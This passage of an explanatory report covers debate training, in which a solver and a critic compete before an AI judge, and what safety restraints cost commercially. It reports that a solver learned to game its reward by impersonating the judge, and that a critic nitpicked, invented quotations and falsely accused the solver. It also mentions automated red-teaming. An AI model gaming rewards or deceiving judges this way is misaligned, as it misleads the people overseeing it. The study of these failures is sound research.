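| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak was small, but the critic mattered more afterwards. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained comments posing as another participant, such as the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and this kind of cheating didn't develop. Stable accuracy is valuable to developers who can't check whether answers are correct, because they wouldn't know when to stop training.

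The critic behaved less well, even in a version whose instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. It learned to nitpick and almost never conceded, because its reward depended on the solver losing. A version with openly adversarial instructions learned the same behaviour. This is direct evidence that a competitive reward can override an instruction to be fair. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.

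In early trials without a word limit, the critic also wrote very long critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, although they can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to easier problems, which left that model less to learn.

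A rival that only offers another answer gives a judge little help in finding errors, whereas a critic's reward depends on exposing them. When the researchers had the judge compare two solutions, reward hacking developed faster than when it judged one alone. El and Zou's models also learned from an audience choosing between two messages. However, arguments in mathematics can be checked against definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise misleading arguments on subjective questions.

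Developers also use competition to find weaknesses in their models before release. Cai and colleagues review methods in which an attacker learns to write prompts that cause harmful output and a defender learns to resist them. This contest, too, is useful because the attacker gains by revealing the defender's faults.

### What the restraints cost

In some of these tests, helpful or limited systems did not lose to unrestricted ones, a risk that might lead a company to reject such methods even if it accepts that they work. People preferred the programming assistant that left decisions to them, and debate produced more accurate answers than training on the judge alone. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Buyers often want a system that serves them, so training it to do so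 can be a commercial advantage.

Debate training also needed more steps to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch improved the solver's first answers. Waiting for permission takes time too, and the off-switch game does not account for this delay. In the earlier example, a robot with 95 percent confidence gains 0.5 points by asking a person who never errs, so it does better not to ask if the delay loses it 1 point. A short delay could lose far more in fast trading or cyber conflict.

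A restraint is also likely to reduce performance more when it rules out winning moves. A Go program limited to familiar human moves would lose to one without that limit, and text-adventure agents with an artificial conscience usually earned fewer points. But the racing program Sophy beat champion drivers even though its training penalised collisions, so a program can still win under some restraints.

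None of these experiments tested a restrained system against an unrestrained one in an open market, so the size of the commercial disadvantage is unknown. Even a small disadvantage could matter if buyers keep choosing the cheaper or more profitable system, as the theory of market selection predicts. A rule that applied to every competitor would remove the disadvantage, although they might all pay more for training or work more slowly.
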